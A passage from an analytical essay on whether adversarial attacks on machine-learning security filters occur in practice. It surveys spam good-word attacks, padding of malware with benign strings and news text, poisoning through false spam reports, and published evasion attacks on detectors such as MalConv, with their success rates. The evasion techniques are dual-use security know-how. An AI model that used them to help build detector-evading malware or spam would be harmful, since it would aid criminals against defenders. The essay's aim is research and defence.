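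The argument is convincing, but it concerns the limit on δ more than the computation. An attacker who may change anything also gives an algorithm more options. The gradient attack on MalConv, for example, appended up to 10,000 bytes with no attempt at subtlety. Gilmer and colleagues also accepted that attackers target learned models. They preferred to define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and they counted spam images made from scratch to get past a filter as a widespread real case. They objected that the defense papers had little to do with such cases.

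They did give one reason attackers might not bother with adversarial attacks. Statistical malware detectors are known to make mistakes, so companies often use them where attackers would gain little by fooling them, such as to catch known malware from unsophisticated authors or to send suspicious files to the right analyst.

### When a robust model is worth having

If attacks are rare, a defender may be better off ignoring them. A robust model, one that an attacker cannot easily fool, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training it can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. Raff and colleagues calculate when robustness is worth the loss of accuracy.

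Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the fraction of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. The normal model gets every attack wrong, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If all errors cost the same, the expected cost per input is:

*normal model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p*

*robust model: 1 − A + z*

The two are equal when z = A × p. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, it must lose less than a hundredth of a point, which rules out almost every robust model.

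Errors rarely do equal harm, however, and the difference affects the answer. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the robust model can lose about 8.7 points by the same comparison. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance in a loan fraud where the money has already left the country.

The result depends equally on p, which nobody has measured. Raff and colleagues rate white-box evasion as "impractical" and poisoning as "unrealistic" or "impractical", with p close to zero, and say that these values come from the scenario and their own judgment. They rate black-box evasion as realistic, with a low p. They also suggest that the difficulty of white-box attacks probably explains why nobody has observed adversarial attacks in the wild. A vendor who sets p near zero because there are no reports is relying on the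 same lack of evidence as everyone else. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies audit a random sample of predictions, which would at least give an upper bound on p.

The conclusion of *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* covers most business uses of machine learning, but antivirus software is close to being the exception. In the Cylance case, the paper calls robust methods "one of the only viable options", because home users can buy the product and anyone who has it can take it apart. The paper's title is therefore somewhat misleading for a company that sells malware detectors.

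### Could the attacks be there unseen?

The main objection to this argument is that a successful attack would leave nothing to find. A detector raises no alert when it passes a malicious file, and a company that discovers the intrusion months later has little reason to publish it. An investigator who eventually gets the file will want to know what it stole, and probably won't ask why the detector passed it.

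This is a serious objection, but many evasions are discovered later. The 6,315 files in EMBER2024 that no product detected at first are successful evasions of some kind, and researchers can study them. Recipients also catch some of the phishing emails that filters miss. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues analysed ten months of phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies and been reported by people there.

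An investigator could look for several signs of optimized attacks in such a collection. One is how much the author added to the file. In the toy detector, the white-box author adds exactly 16 strings, the smallest number that works, while someone who is guessing will usually add too few or far too many. The investigator could also remove material the program doesn't need to run and score the file again. If one vendor's model changes its verdict and the other models' scores hardly change, the author was probably working against that model or a copy of it.

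Attackers who used adversarial attacks on a large scale would be easier to catch. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, who wrote on Twitter that the expensive part is engineering a tool that can produce "a diverse set of attacks with no obvious watermarks", not the optimization. A cruder tool would leave the same pattern in thousands of files, and malware analysts spend much of their time looking for such patterns.

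The best evidence would be attackers' own tools, such as a substitute model on a seized computer or a program sold on a criminal forum that tests malware against a copy of a vendor's detector. Either would show how an attacker had made his files, which the files alone often can't. Police seizures depend on luck, but sellers have to advertise, and security companies read the forums. Raff and colleagues have no such program among their eight cases. But a spy agency that used one computed file against one target would not need to advertise.

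The lack of evidence therefore counts heavily against common use by criminals, but hardly at all against rare use by a skilled attacker. The boldest forecast, which Gartner's David Cearley gave on stage, was that 30% of all cyberattacks would use these methods by 2022. If the methods had been that common, somebody would have run into them.

Apruzzese and colleagues are less certain than their title suggests. Near the end of the slides for their conference talk, they return to whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." On their poster, they allow that maybe some do. They call the proof a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is impossible to supply. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* explains that to be certain about a page, one would have to ask the attacker who made it. The team called for research into the forensics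 of adversarial examples. In 2023 two of its members, Anderson and Kevin Roundy, gave a talk on phishing sites found in the wild. According to the summary in Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, the talk covered 11 tactics that phishers use and a measurement of how far they automate the creation of adversarial attacks.

The word "gradients" also makes the title's claim narrower than it sounds. An attacker can optimize an attack without computing a gradient by changing a file at random, keeping whatever lowers the detector's score, and repeating. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers such an attacker and assumes that he works much as a gradient attacker would, except that he picks candidate changes at random.

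Researchers have since repeated the claim more often than they have tested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives its own reasons why gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients or query the system, and the features of network traffic constrain one another. But the paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for its statement that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection, and their data were about phishing and almost four years old by then.

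## The case that simple manipulation of machine-learning filters was already common

On a third view, attackers have manipulated machine-learning models by hand since the early spam filters, and adversarial attacks are rare only if one counts just the optimized ones. The phishers who blurred and cropped company logos in 2022, for example, probably didn't compute their changes, but they still caused a machine-learning model to make mistakes.

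Research on adversarial machine learning is also older than the forecasts. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, reports that this research was well established before 2014 and that a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments took place as early as 2007. Much of the early work was about spam.

### Good words against spam filters

A statistical spam filter learns from labeled mail how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate messages. The most popular early method was naive Bayes, which treats words as independent of one another. It starts with the overall odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by a ratio for each word:

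*odds of spam = (amount of spam ÷ amount of legitimate mail) × (ratio for word 1) × (ratio for word 2) × …*

The ratio for a word is the share of spam that contains it divided by the share of legitimate mail that contains it. Here is an invented filter that has learned from equal amounts of both and blocks any message with odds above 10 to 1:

| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Ratio |
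|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 8% | 0.1% | 80 |
| discount | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 1/10 |
| Thursday | 2% | 10% | 1/5 |

A message with "pills" and "discount" has odds of 80 × 5, or 400 to 1, of being spam, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the odds to 40 to 1, and adding "Thursday" as well lowers them to 8 to 1, so the message gets through even though it still advertises pills. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights, with negative weights for the good words. The filter then has the same form as the toy malware detector, and the two added words serve the same purpose as the 16 benign strings.

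Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), describe this as one of spammers' most common techniques, though they give no count. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, a different way of choosing the weights. They then worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

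| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes things worse | Makes things worse | None |
| Common in English (best list) | 898 | 845 | None |
| Common in English but rare in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 | None |
| First good words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

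Random words backfired because so much spam already contained them. A spammer can build the lists in the second and third rows without access to the filter. Both lists require some ordinary English text, and the third row's also requires a collection of spam. A spammer who uses these lists is guessing with some care, so this is a model-aware manual attack.

The last two rows are optimized attacks. The spammer's software starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and changes them word by word until they differ by a single word but the filter still blocks one and passes the other. It then adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked message. If the message gets through, the word is a good one. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test emails was a reasonable number to send to get 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter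 protected only 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, missing 31% less spam, but it was much easier to beat with tested words because it gave some good words very large weights. The best tested words reduced the amount of spam blocked by 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on altered messages, each blocked about as much spam as it had before the attack. The experiment assumes that the filter's owner can collect and label the new spam faster than the spammer can find new words.

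It's harder to say what spammers were really doing. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that vendors' opinions on whether adding words to spam helped it get past filters depended on what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters were not Bayesian, said the trick worked. Process Software, whose filter was Bayesian and which therefore had a reason to play the attacks down, said the trick had little if any success, but that such tricks still appeared very frequently in spam.

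Spammers' intent can only be inferred. Adding words typical of legitimate mail makes little sense unless the filter counts such words in a message's favor, as a statistical filter does. Random words are more ambiguous. They also make every copy of a message different, so they may have been a generic way to evade filters that look for identical copies. In one of Graham-Cumming's tests, adding random words got only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered.

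A later case from Gmail looks more deliberate. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who noticed that if an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. He put the names of many reputable websites in an earlier, invisible part. No recipient would see them, so he must have meant them for software. But Gmail combines learned classifiers with a reputation system, and he could have been targeting either. If he was targeting the classifiers, this was a model-aware manual attack.

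### Clean features in malware

In July 2019, Microsoft's Defender team wrote that attackers "routinely" tried to unbalance its models by adding clean features (traits typical of harmless software) to malware. The team's main example was digital signatures. Attackers had posed as legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates, then used them to sign malware such as LockerGoga, ransomware that hit industrial companies in early 2019.

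The signatures are well documented, but the motive is less clear. Attackers have good reason to sign malware even when no learned model is involved, because a valid signature can also win the trust of users and of other security software. Signed malware is better counted as generic evasion unless something suggests that the attacker had a model in mind. Microsoft also mentioned a case much closer to an adversarial attack, but it was researchers who appended strings from a computer game to malware to lower a model's score.

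Microsoft's answer was a monotonic model, in which adding a feature to a file can never lower its score. If file x′ has all the features of file x and perhaps some more, then:

*score(x′) ≥ score(x)*

In the toy detector, this means changing the weight on benign strings from −0.1 to 0. The packed file with the suspicious import then scores 3.5 whether its author adds 16 strings or 16,000. To get the file past the detector, the author has to remove a feature that raises the score, which is harder if the program needs that feature.

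The drawback is that benign features no longer lower the scores of harmless files either. A legitimate installer that is packed, has the suspicious import and contains 20 benign strings used to score 1.5 and pass. It now scores 3.5, and the product blocks it. The vendor can raise the threshold to avoid such false alarms, but then more malware gets through. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues call this loss of performance the "cost of security" in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), the paper that prompted Microsoft's work.

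Microsoft saw the same loss in practice, so it ran its monotonic models alongside its ordinary ones. It deployed the first in late 2018 and had three by July 2019. One of them blocked malware that no other model blocked on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

That large number shows that clean features in malware were a practical problem, but not how many attackers put them there to fool a model. The figure is a count of devices, so one widely distributed program could account for many of them, and some of the clean features may have been there for other reasons.

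### News stories in TrickBot and Emotet

In early 2020 the security researchers Vitali Kremez and MalwareHunterTeam found text about the impeachment of Donald Trump in samples of TrickBot, a program that steals banking details. According to Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020), one sample had parts of a story from *The Independent* in the fields that give a Windows program's name and description. Another had text from CNN in its metadata. Trend Micro found a different story about Trump in samples of Emotet, a program that criminals used to install TrickBot.

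Kremez thought the malware's authors were adding "goodware" strings to get past machine-learning engines that examine files without running them. In BleepingComputer's *Malware Tries to Trump Security Software With POTUS Impeachment*, he linked the technique to a known way around Cylance's model. If he was right, this was a model-aware manual attack, much like that of the author in the toy example who pastes in text from an ordinary program.

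However, the same article gives an explanation that doesn't involve machine learning. Criminals commonly run malware through a crypter, a program that encrypts or disguises the malware's code, and many crypters add harmless text from books or news stories in the hope that security software has whitelisted it. TrickBot's developers may not have known what their crypter added. Trend Micro doesn't report whether removing the text changed any detector's score, a test that would at least have shown whether adding it worked.

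The technique continued after the impeachment. TechRadar's *Malware strains using coronavirus to avoid detection* reported that crypters were using coronavirus news. Zix's *Text of Kenosha Protests Article Used for Word Stuffing in TrickBot Attachment* described an attachment containing text from a CNN article about protests in Wisconsin in 2020. Zix, an email security company, inferred that the attackers were more likely to be targeting machine-learning classifiers than ordinary email filters, though its product caught the email anyway. These reports are good evidence that attackers regularly padded malware with news text, but weaker evidence of their intent.

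### Altered images in online advertising

The largest collection of handmade evasions involves filters for sexual images. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched just over 4 million images from two Chinese social media sites, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, for explicit advertisements altered to get past automatic checks. Their software first kept only images containing text or a QR code, because an advertisement needs contact details. It then found the people in each image and examined them separately, so that clutter elsewhere in the picture mattered less.

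It found 4,353 such images, of which 48.9% had added noise, 34.8% had something covering part of the picture, 24.9% were rotated and 19.0% were blurred. Fewer had altered colors, an added texture or a second picture showing through. About a fifth combined at least three techniques. Four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, all missed 35.6% of the images.

That figure is not the advertisers' success rate, because Yuan and colleagues left out every image that all four detectors caught. It does show that crude changes could defeat several commercial models at once. The researchers also distorted 250 ordinary explicit images themselves. Turning a picture by 45 degrees made it much harder for the Google and Yahoo models to recognize, while turning it by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference, which an advertiser could find out by trying a few angles.

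The alterations make the pictures worse as advertisements, so the advertisers probably made them to fool an automatic check. They may not have known whether the check used machine learning, but most of these cases are best classified as model-aware manual attacks. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of a single picture.

Yuan and colleagues also looked for optimized attacks. They searched the collection for clear images that got past all four detectors with barely visible changes, and found none. To test whether their software could find such images, they made 200 with a published gradient method, and the software caught 196. They concluded that the advertisers were probably using a fixed set of tricks rather than gradient descent.

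This is better evidence than an incident database can provide, because the researchers searched for the attacks and tested their search. But they looked only for changes that a viewer would hardly notice. The advertisers did not need to keep their changes small, as Gilmer and colleagues had argued about attackers in general. If an advertiser had computed visible noise, the image would look much like the 2,130 noisy images that the researchers attributed to simpler methods.

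### How outsiders reach the training data

In the spam literature of the 2000s, "poisoning" often meant adding words typical of legitimate email to a spam message, which is evasion. Outsiders have two main ways to reach the training data itself.

User feedback is one way to manipulate a filter. Lowd and Meek used Hotmail messages labeled by the volunteers who received them, and noted that some volunteers might mislabel mail on purpose. A spammer can open many accounts, send spam to them and report it as legitimate. If the provider trains on those reports, the filter learns to associate the spammer's words with legitimate mail.

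Suppose the invented filter above learned from 100,000 spam messages and 100,000 legitimate ones. The spammer then falsely reports another 2,000 messages containing both "pills" and "discount" as legitimate, adding about 1% of the training data. The share of legitimate mail with "pills" rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%, and the share with "discount" rises from 2% to about 3.9%. After the filter retrains, the odds for his original message drop from 400 to 1 to about 9.7 to 1, so it passes without any good words.

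The other route is through shared sample collections such as VirusTotal, whose files and verdicts become training data for new detectors. An attacker can influence the labels indirectly by uploading files that he expects antivirus products to label in a certain way.

Attackers can also try to poison a filter that trains on its own verdicts. Graham-Cumming tested this on a filter that learned from every message it classified. He sent it spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. These filled the filter's record of spam with words that would never occur again, which made the real spam words look less common. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages past the filter. Graham-Cumming judged poisoning "real, but either impractical or defeatable", and the owner could defeat this attack by deleting rare words from the filter's records.

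Other laboratory attacks required much less of the attacker. Blaine Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make a spam filter unusable by sending spam full of dictionary words until the filter starts blocking ordinary mail. A targeted version kept a chosen email out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

A backdoor attack is more selective. The attacker adds training examples that carry a particular pattern, so that the trained model changes its prediction whenever the pattern appears, according to lecture notes from Northeastern University. In the "clean-label" version, he doesn't control the labels. To attack a malware detector, he could upload harmless programs that share an unusual trait and let the antivirus products correctly label them benign. A detector trained on these programs might learn to treat the trait as a sign of safety,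 and he could then build that trait into his malware.

### Recorded attempts at poisoning

Gmail is the clearest real case. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defenses against abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attacks worked or how many false reports they involved. The spammers' intent is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because it's hard to think of an innocent reason to report spam as legitimate on that scale. They may have wanted to improve the reputation of their sending addresses as well as change what the classifier learned. Nothing in his account suggests that they used an algorithm to choose which messages to report, so these were probably model-aware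 manual attacks, even if software submitted the reports.

To limit such attacks, Bursztein recommends capping how much of the training data any small group of users can supply. He also suggests comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same mail, and releasing it only if it classifies a fixed set of known examples correctly. These measures would make a flood of false reports less effective and easier to notice.

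The VirusTotal case in MITRE ATLAS is much less certain. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities that includes a copy of the case, says McAfee researchers noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples to a sharing platform in a short time. All had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that this person had used a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code to produce variants of one original file.

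According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the case record, *VirusTotal Poisoning*, several vendors began to classify the variants as that ransomware family even though most of the files would not run. The record also states that the samples poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to identify the family.

The uploads and the vendors' labels are observations, but the last step is only an inference. Neither copy names a detector that trained on the files and later made a mistake because of them. Neither identifies the uploader or gives a motive, and the uploader could have been a researcher or hobbyist trying out the tool. Even if the uploader meant to poison a model, nothing indicates that the automatic rewriting was optimized against any detector, so it would not count as an optimized attack. Without knowing the motive, one can't confidently place the case in any of the three classes.

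People noticed both cases because one involved masses of false reports and the other a sudden rise in one ransomware family. A clean-label backdoor would leave only harmless, correctly labeled files, which nobody investigates. The lack of known backdoor attacks on malware detectors is therefore weaker evidence of rarity than the lack of gradient-made images in the study by Yuan and colleagues.

### Whether these cases make the forecasts true

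Someone who prefers the narrow definition can reply that the forecasts are true only if they are broadened to include these cases. McAfee had described attackers who would study a defender's model, copy it and use the copy to develop attacks, but pasting a news story into a file doesn't require a copy of the model. And if spammers were already adding good words in 2005, then a warning in 2017 that criminals would try to fool learned models described an old practice.

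The reply is partly right. None of these cases shows the increase that McAfee predicted for 2018, and the first of the four Gmail attempts came at about the same time as the forecast. The cases also don't support Gartner's 30% figure, because they include no total from which to calculate a share.

The broad definition predates the forecasts. Lowd and Meek described adding "good words" to spam as an attack on statistical filters more than ten years before the vendors made their predictions, and Gilmer and colleagues also preferred a definition that includes handmade inputs. Some of the forecasts were themselves broad. Gartner's list of methods included "training-data poisoning" and did not require an algorithm to design the poison, so the Gmail attempts fit it. Fortinet's prediction that criminals would train security devices to ignore certain things describes much the same method, though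 nobody has shown that the Gmail spammers succeeded.

The boundary of the narrow definition is also less clear than it looks. Bursztein describes criminal services that test files against every antivirus product, and automated packers sold with a guarantee that their output will be undetectable. If a seller combined the two so that software repacked and retested a file until it passed, this would be an optimized attack by black-box search, even if the seller didn't know that any of the products used machine learning. Bursztein doesn't say that anyone had built such a system.

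## Whether laboratory attacks carry over to deployed products

A criminal service that repacked and retested files until they passed would need only the products' verdicts. Researchers often assumed much more access in the attacks they published from 2016 onward, and they tested most of these attacks on detectors they had trained themselves or downloaded. A high success rate against such a detector shows that the method can work, but a criminal also has to build a file that runs and get it past a model he can't examine, possibly with other defenses behind it.

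### The main attacks on malware detectors

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues published one of the first of these attacks in 2016, against a neural network that classified Android apps. The network took its features from each app's manifest, a file that lists the app's parts and the permissions it requests. The attacker needs white-box access to compute the gradient, which he uses to find the missing entry that would lower the malicious score most. He adds that entry and repeats the process until the app passes. He only adds entries, because an unused permission usually doesn't affect how an app runs, but removing one it needs may break it. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (Kozák and Jureček, 2023) puts the attack's success rate at up to 63%. Grosse's team had built the detector themselves, so the figure doesn't show how well a commercial product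 would have done.

In the same year Weilin Xu, Yanjun Qi and David Evans attacked detectors of malicious PDF files without using gradients. They used genetic programming, in which software makes many random variants of a file, keeps the ones that come closest to the goal, and varies those again. The attacker doesn't have to know how the detector works, but he needs its score for each variant, because he couldn't tell from a "blocked" verdict alone which variants were closer to passing. He also has to check that each variant still does its damage, for example by opening it in an isolated environment. The search produced real files that research classifiers passed, which is more convincing evidence than a list of numbers representing a file. A mail filter that hides its scores and detects floods of similar attachments would be a harder target.

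In MalGAN, which Weiwei Hu and Ying Tan published in 2017, the attacker trains a neural network to imitate the target detector. A second network, the generator, proposes additions to the list of Windows functions that a malicious program calls, and the attacker uses the first network's gradient to improve the proposals. Kozák and Jureček report that MalGAN achieved near-perfect evasion of the target, but that rate applies to lists of function calls rather than working malware. Hu and Tan gave no method for turning a modified list back into a program. The attacker also has to know which calls the target detector checks.

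Hyrum Anderson and colleagues, then at Endgame, worked on real files. Their software, which they presented in 2017 and described in a paper in 2018, uses reinforcement learning to choose a sequence of changes that should not affect a program's behavior, such as renaming a section or adding an unused one. It receives a reward when the detector passes the file. Using only the detector's verdicts, the software evaded a detector built from decision trees 24% of the time, according to Kozák and Jureček. This fits the "very modest rates" that Anderson and Siva Kumar mentioned in their list for 2018. Kozák and Jureček also warn that many builders of such tools check only in theory that the altered programs still work, and that tests have shown this isn't enough.

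### Padding bytes and the MalConv network

The attacks that add bytes to the end of a file to fool MalConv, the network that reads a program's raw bytes, gave some of the highest figures and also the most confusing ones. MalConv first converts each byte into a list of eight numbers, called an embedding. The attacker starts with random padding and shifts each padding byte's embedding, e, in the direction that makes the file look more benign:

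*new e = e − ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to e)*

The loss measures how far the network's output is from "benign", and ε sets the size of the step. The new embedding usually doesn't match any real byte, so the attacker picks the byte with the closest embedding.

Bojan Kolosnjaji and colleagues repeated such steps many times and reported in 2018 that they had evaded MalConv with 60% of files while changing less than 1% of the bytes. Suciu and colleagues rebuilt this attack and got no files through. Random padding also failed for them, though the earlier paper had reported up to 15% success with it. Suciu's network fills the empty space after a short file with a special marker, while Kolosnjaji's team used the byte value 0. Suciu's team also noticed that some padding bytes kept cycling through values without settling on one. Both results could be correct, but a criminal who had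 read only the first paper would have expected the attack to work and might have wasted weeks on it.

Suciu and colleagues' attack reached 71% with a single large step, by exploiting a weakness of MalConv. The network cuts a file into 500-byte windows, and each of its 128 filters keeps only its strongest response from anywhere in the file. Enough well-chosen padding can therefore crowd out the evidence from the real program. The same attack succeeded 33% of the time on a publicly available MalConv trained on less data.

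Suciu and colleagues also tried changing bytes in the gaps that compilers leave between a program's sections for alignment. Changing about 1,000 bytes in these gaps got 27% of the files past their large model, against roughly 20% for the same number of bytes at the end of the file. The padding attack is also limited because MalConv reads only the first 2 MB of a file, and 13% of the malware they sampled was already longer than that.

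### From numbers back to a working file

MalGAN did not convert its lists of numbers back into working files. Park and Yener, following Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues, call this conversion the inverse feature-mapping problem. Several files may produce the same numbers, and perhaps none of them contains the original malware's logic.

An attacker who works in problem space changes the file itself. If z is the file, T the change he makes to it and φ the software that extracts the features, he needs:

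*score(φ(T(z))) < t, where T(z) still does its job*

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints on the changes an attacker makes to an object in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2020). The attacker must be able to make the change, and the change must preserve what the object does. The result must also look plausible to anyone who inspects it, which matters more for a phishing page than for a program that nobody reads. The change must also survive any processing the defender does before scoring the object. For example, a vendor who removed everything after the official end of a program would undo all the padding attacks on MalConv, whatever their success rates in the laboratory.

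Changing a file can also change features that the attacker wanted to leave alone. Suppose the toy detector also added 0.05 to the score for every string, benign or not. Each benign string would lower the score by only 0.05 instead of 0.1, so the attacker would need to add 31 of them instead of 16, ignoring the strings already in the file. An algorithm that treated the two features as independent would stop adding strings too early.

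Network traffic restricts an attacker's changes even more. Suppose an intrusion detector uses the number of packets in a flow, the total bytes and the average packet size. A flow with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average of 500 bytes. An algorithm working in feature space might raise the average to 900 and leave the other two numbers alone, but no real traffic can have those values, because the average is the total divided by the number of packets. The attacker also controls only his own side of the connection, not what the server sends back.

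An attacker who could edit the features after the detector extracted them would escape these limits, but would already need access to the detector's internals. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticizes an earlier assessment of practicality for considering only attacks of this kind, known as feature-space attacks. It also criticizes two reviews for ignoring that modern models change over time. An attack computed against last month's model may fail after retraining. Blind changes, which require neither knowledge of the model nor queries to it, would not count as optimized attacks, but *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* suggests that they are the most practical attacks on these systems.

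### From one detector to another

Attacks on image classifiers often transfer from one model to another. For malware the record is much worse.

Suciu and colleagues made files that fooled one MalConv network and tried them on another with the same design but different training data. At most 2 of 400 fooled the second network. They ran this test only with single-step attacks, so an attack that took more steps might have transferred better.

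Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, tested three detectors that work in quite different ways. One was MalConv. The second was a random forest, which lets many decision trees vote on features such as byte counts and strings. The third was ssdeep, which breaks a file into chunks, computes a short code for each, and compares the codes with those of known files. The researchers altered malware by rewriting or moving pieces of its code without changing what the code did. They aimed each round at a single detector and stopped working on a file once that detector passed it or the software reached its limits. The table gives the share of malware each detector caught before and after:

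| Attack aimed at | MalConv | Random forest | ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv (2,765 files) | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| Random forest (1,148 files) | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| ssdeep (1,889 files) | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

The attacks always reduced the targeted detector's performance the most, and usually reduced the others' only a little. But the test somewhat favoured the defenders, because the ssdeep database contained the original version of every file. Its high scores therefore show only that the altered files still resembled their originals. ssdeep would not have recognised malware that nobody had caught before.

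Stopping as soon as a file evades one detector also makes the attack less likely to transfer to others. In the earlier toy example, the file with 16 benign strings failed against a second vendor's model, which subtracted only 0.08 per string. With 19 strings, it would have scored 1.98 and passed. An attacker who expects several detectors can keep changing the file after it evades the first, or target all of them from the start.

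Salman and colleagues also tested the three detectors as a voting group on 606 malicious and 101 harmless files. When two votes were needed to block a file, the group caught 94% of the unaltered malware and 76% of the malware altered to evade MalConv. When one vote was enough, it caught almost 99% of the altered malware but blocked 40% of the unaltered harmless files, too many for any vendor to sell such a product. Most of the false alarms came from the random forest, which did unusually badly on these files, so a better set of detectors might make the trade-off less severe.

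The closest thing to a test of transfer against real products comes from Kozák and Jureček. They altered 2,000 malware files with five published tools, each of which worked against MalConv or a public decision-tree model. They then submitted the results to highly rated antivirus products on VirusTotal. The table gives the lowest and highest evasion rates among nine products, with averages calculated from their results:

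| Tool | How it chooses changes | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradient, in added bytes | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Partial DOS | Gradient, in an old part of the file header | 0.4% | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| MAB-Malware | Reinforcement learning | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| AMG, trained | Reinforcement learning | 0.4% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| AMG, random | At random | 2.2% | 34.5% | 11.7% |

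The random version of AMG did far better than its trained version and both gradient tools. It still counts as an optimized attack here because it kept changing each file until the public model accepted the file, up to a limit of 50 changes. Learning which changes fool that model apparently didn't help the trained version against other people's models. Random changes probably transferred better because they altered the files more, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

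When Kozák and Jureček used a second tool to modify the files that a first had failed to get past detection, the best pair of tools reached an average evasion rate of 15.9%, and 44.8% against the weakest product. They didn't check that the altered files still worked, so some of those that evaded detection may have been broken programs that didn't need to be flagged. The test also covered only static detection, whereas a full antivirus product can also monitor what a program does once it runs.

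An attacker does better if he can query the product itself. According to Kozák and Jureček, MAB-Malware evaded MalConv up to 97.7% of the time in its creators' tests, and commercial products up to 48.3% of the time when aimed directly at them. *Dissecting Malware in the Wild* (Spencer and Sun, 2021) describes the same work less favourably, saying that the tool never pushed any of three commercial products below a 50% detection rate within a reasonable number of attempts. Even getting a third of his files past a product would still be useful to a criminal. The figures suggest that transfer is a poor method, not that attacks on products are impossible.

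### When the model is only one layer

Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defense as a stack of layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those by attackers who send many queries to learn how the system reacts. Deep learning is most useful at the bottom layer, which few events reach. The final decision depends on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer who changes one word and posts again may not find out whether the change helped or which layer detected it. The method that found 16 strings for the toy file needs a quick result from a single model.

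Researchers seldom test attacks on deployed products. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed papers from the leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning, 78 of which considered only deep learning. They say that outsiders can rarely access a real system and find it difficult to build a realistic copy.

Layers help most when they fail independently. If an altered page had a 30% chance of passing each of three independent layers, it would pass all three 2.7% of the time. But layers often share components or depend on each other's output, so one change may defeat several at once.

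*Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors* (Roh, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports this for DynaPhish, a multi-stage research system. One model finds logos, buttons and input fields in a screenshot. A second compares the logo with those of known brands, and the system flags the page as phishing if the logo belongs to a brand but the web address doesn't. If no brand matches, a third model checks whether the page asks for a login. DynaPhish can then enter random credentials to see whether the page accepts them, which a genuine site would not. It can also search Google for brands missing from its list.

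Roh and colleagues attacked the whole system in three ways. The first attack requires full knowledge of only the model that finds objects. The attacker overlays a computed pattern on the page so that this model finds nothing, which leaves the later stages little to analyze. The share of phishing pages that DynaPhish caught dropped from 76% to 3%. A second attack let the first model find the logo but fooled the next two, and the share dropped from 78% to 33%.

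In the third attack, which needed no knowledge or computation, the researchers covered part of the logo with a white block. Covering half the logo's width reduced detection from 79% to 48%, while covering half its height reduced it only to 74%. Apruzzese and colleagues saw much the same masking on real phishing pages. It was less effective than the computed attacks, but it takes a phisher almost no effort.

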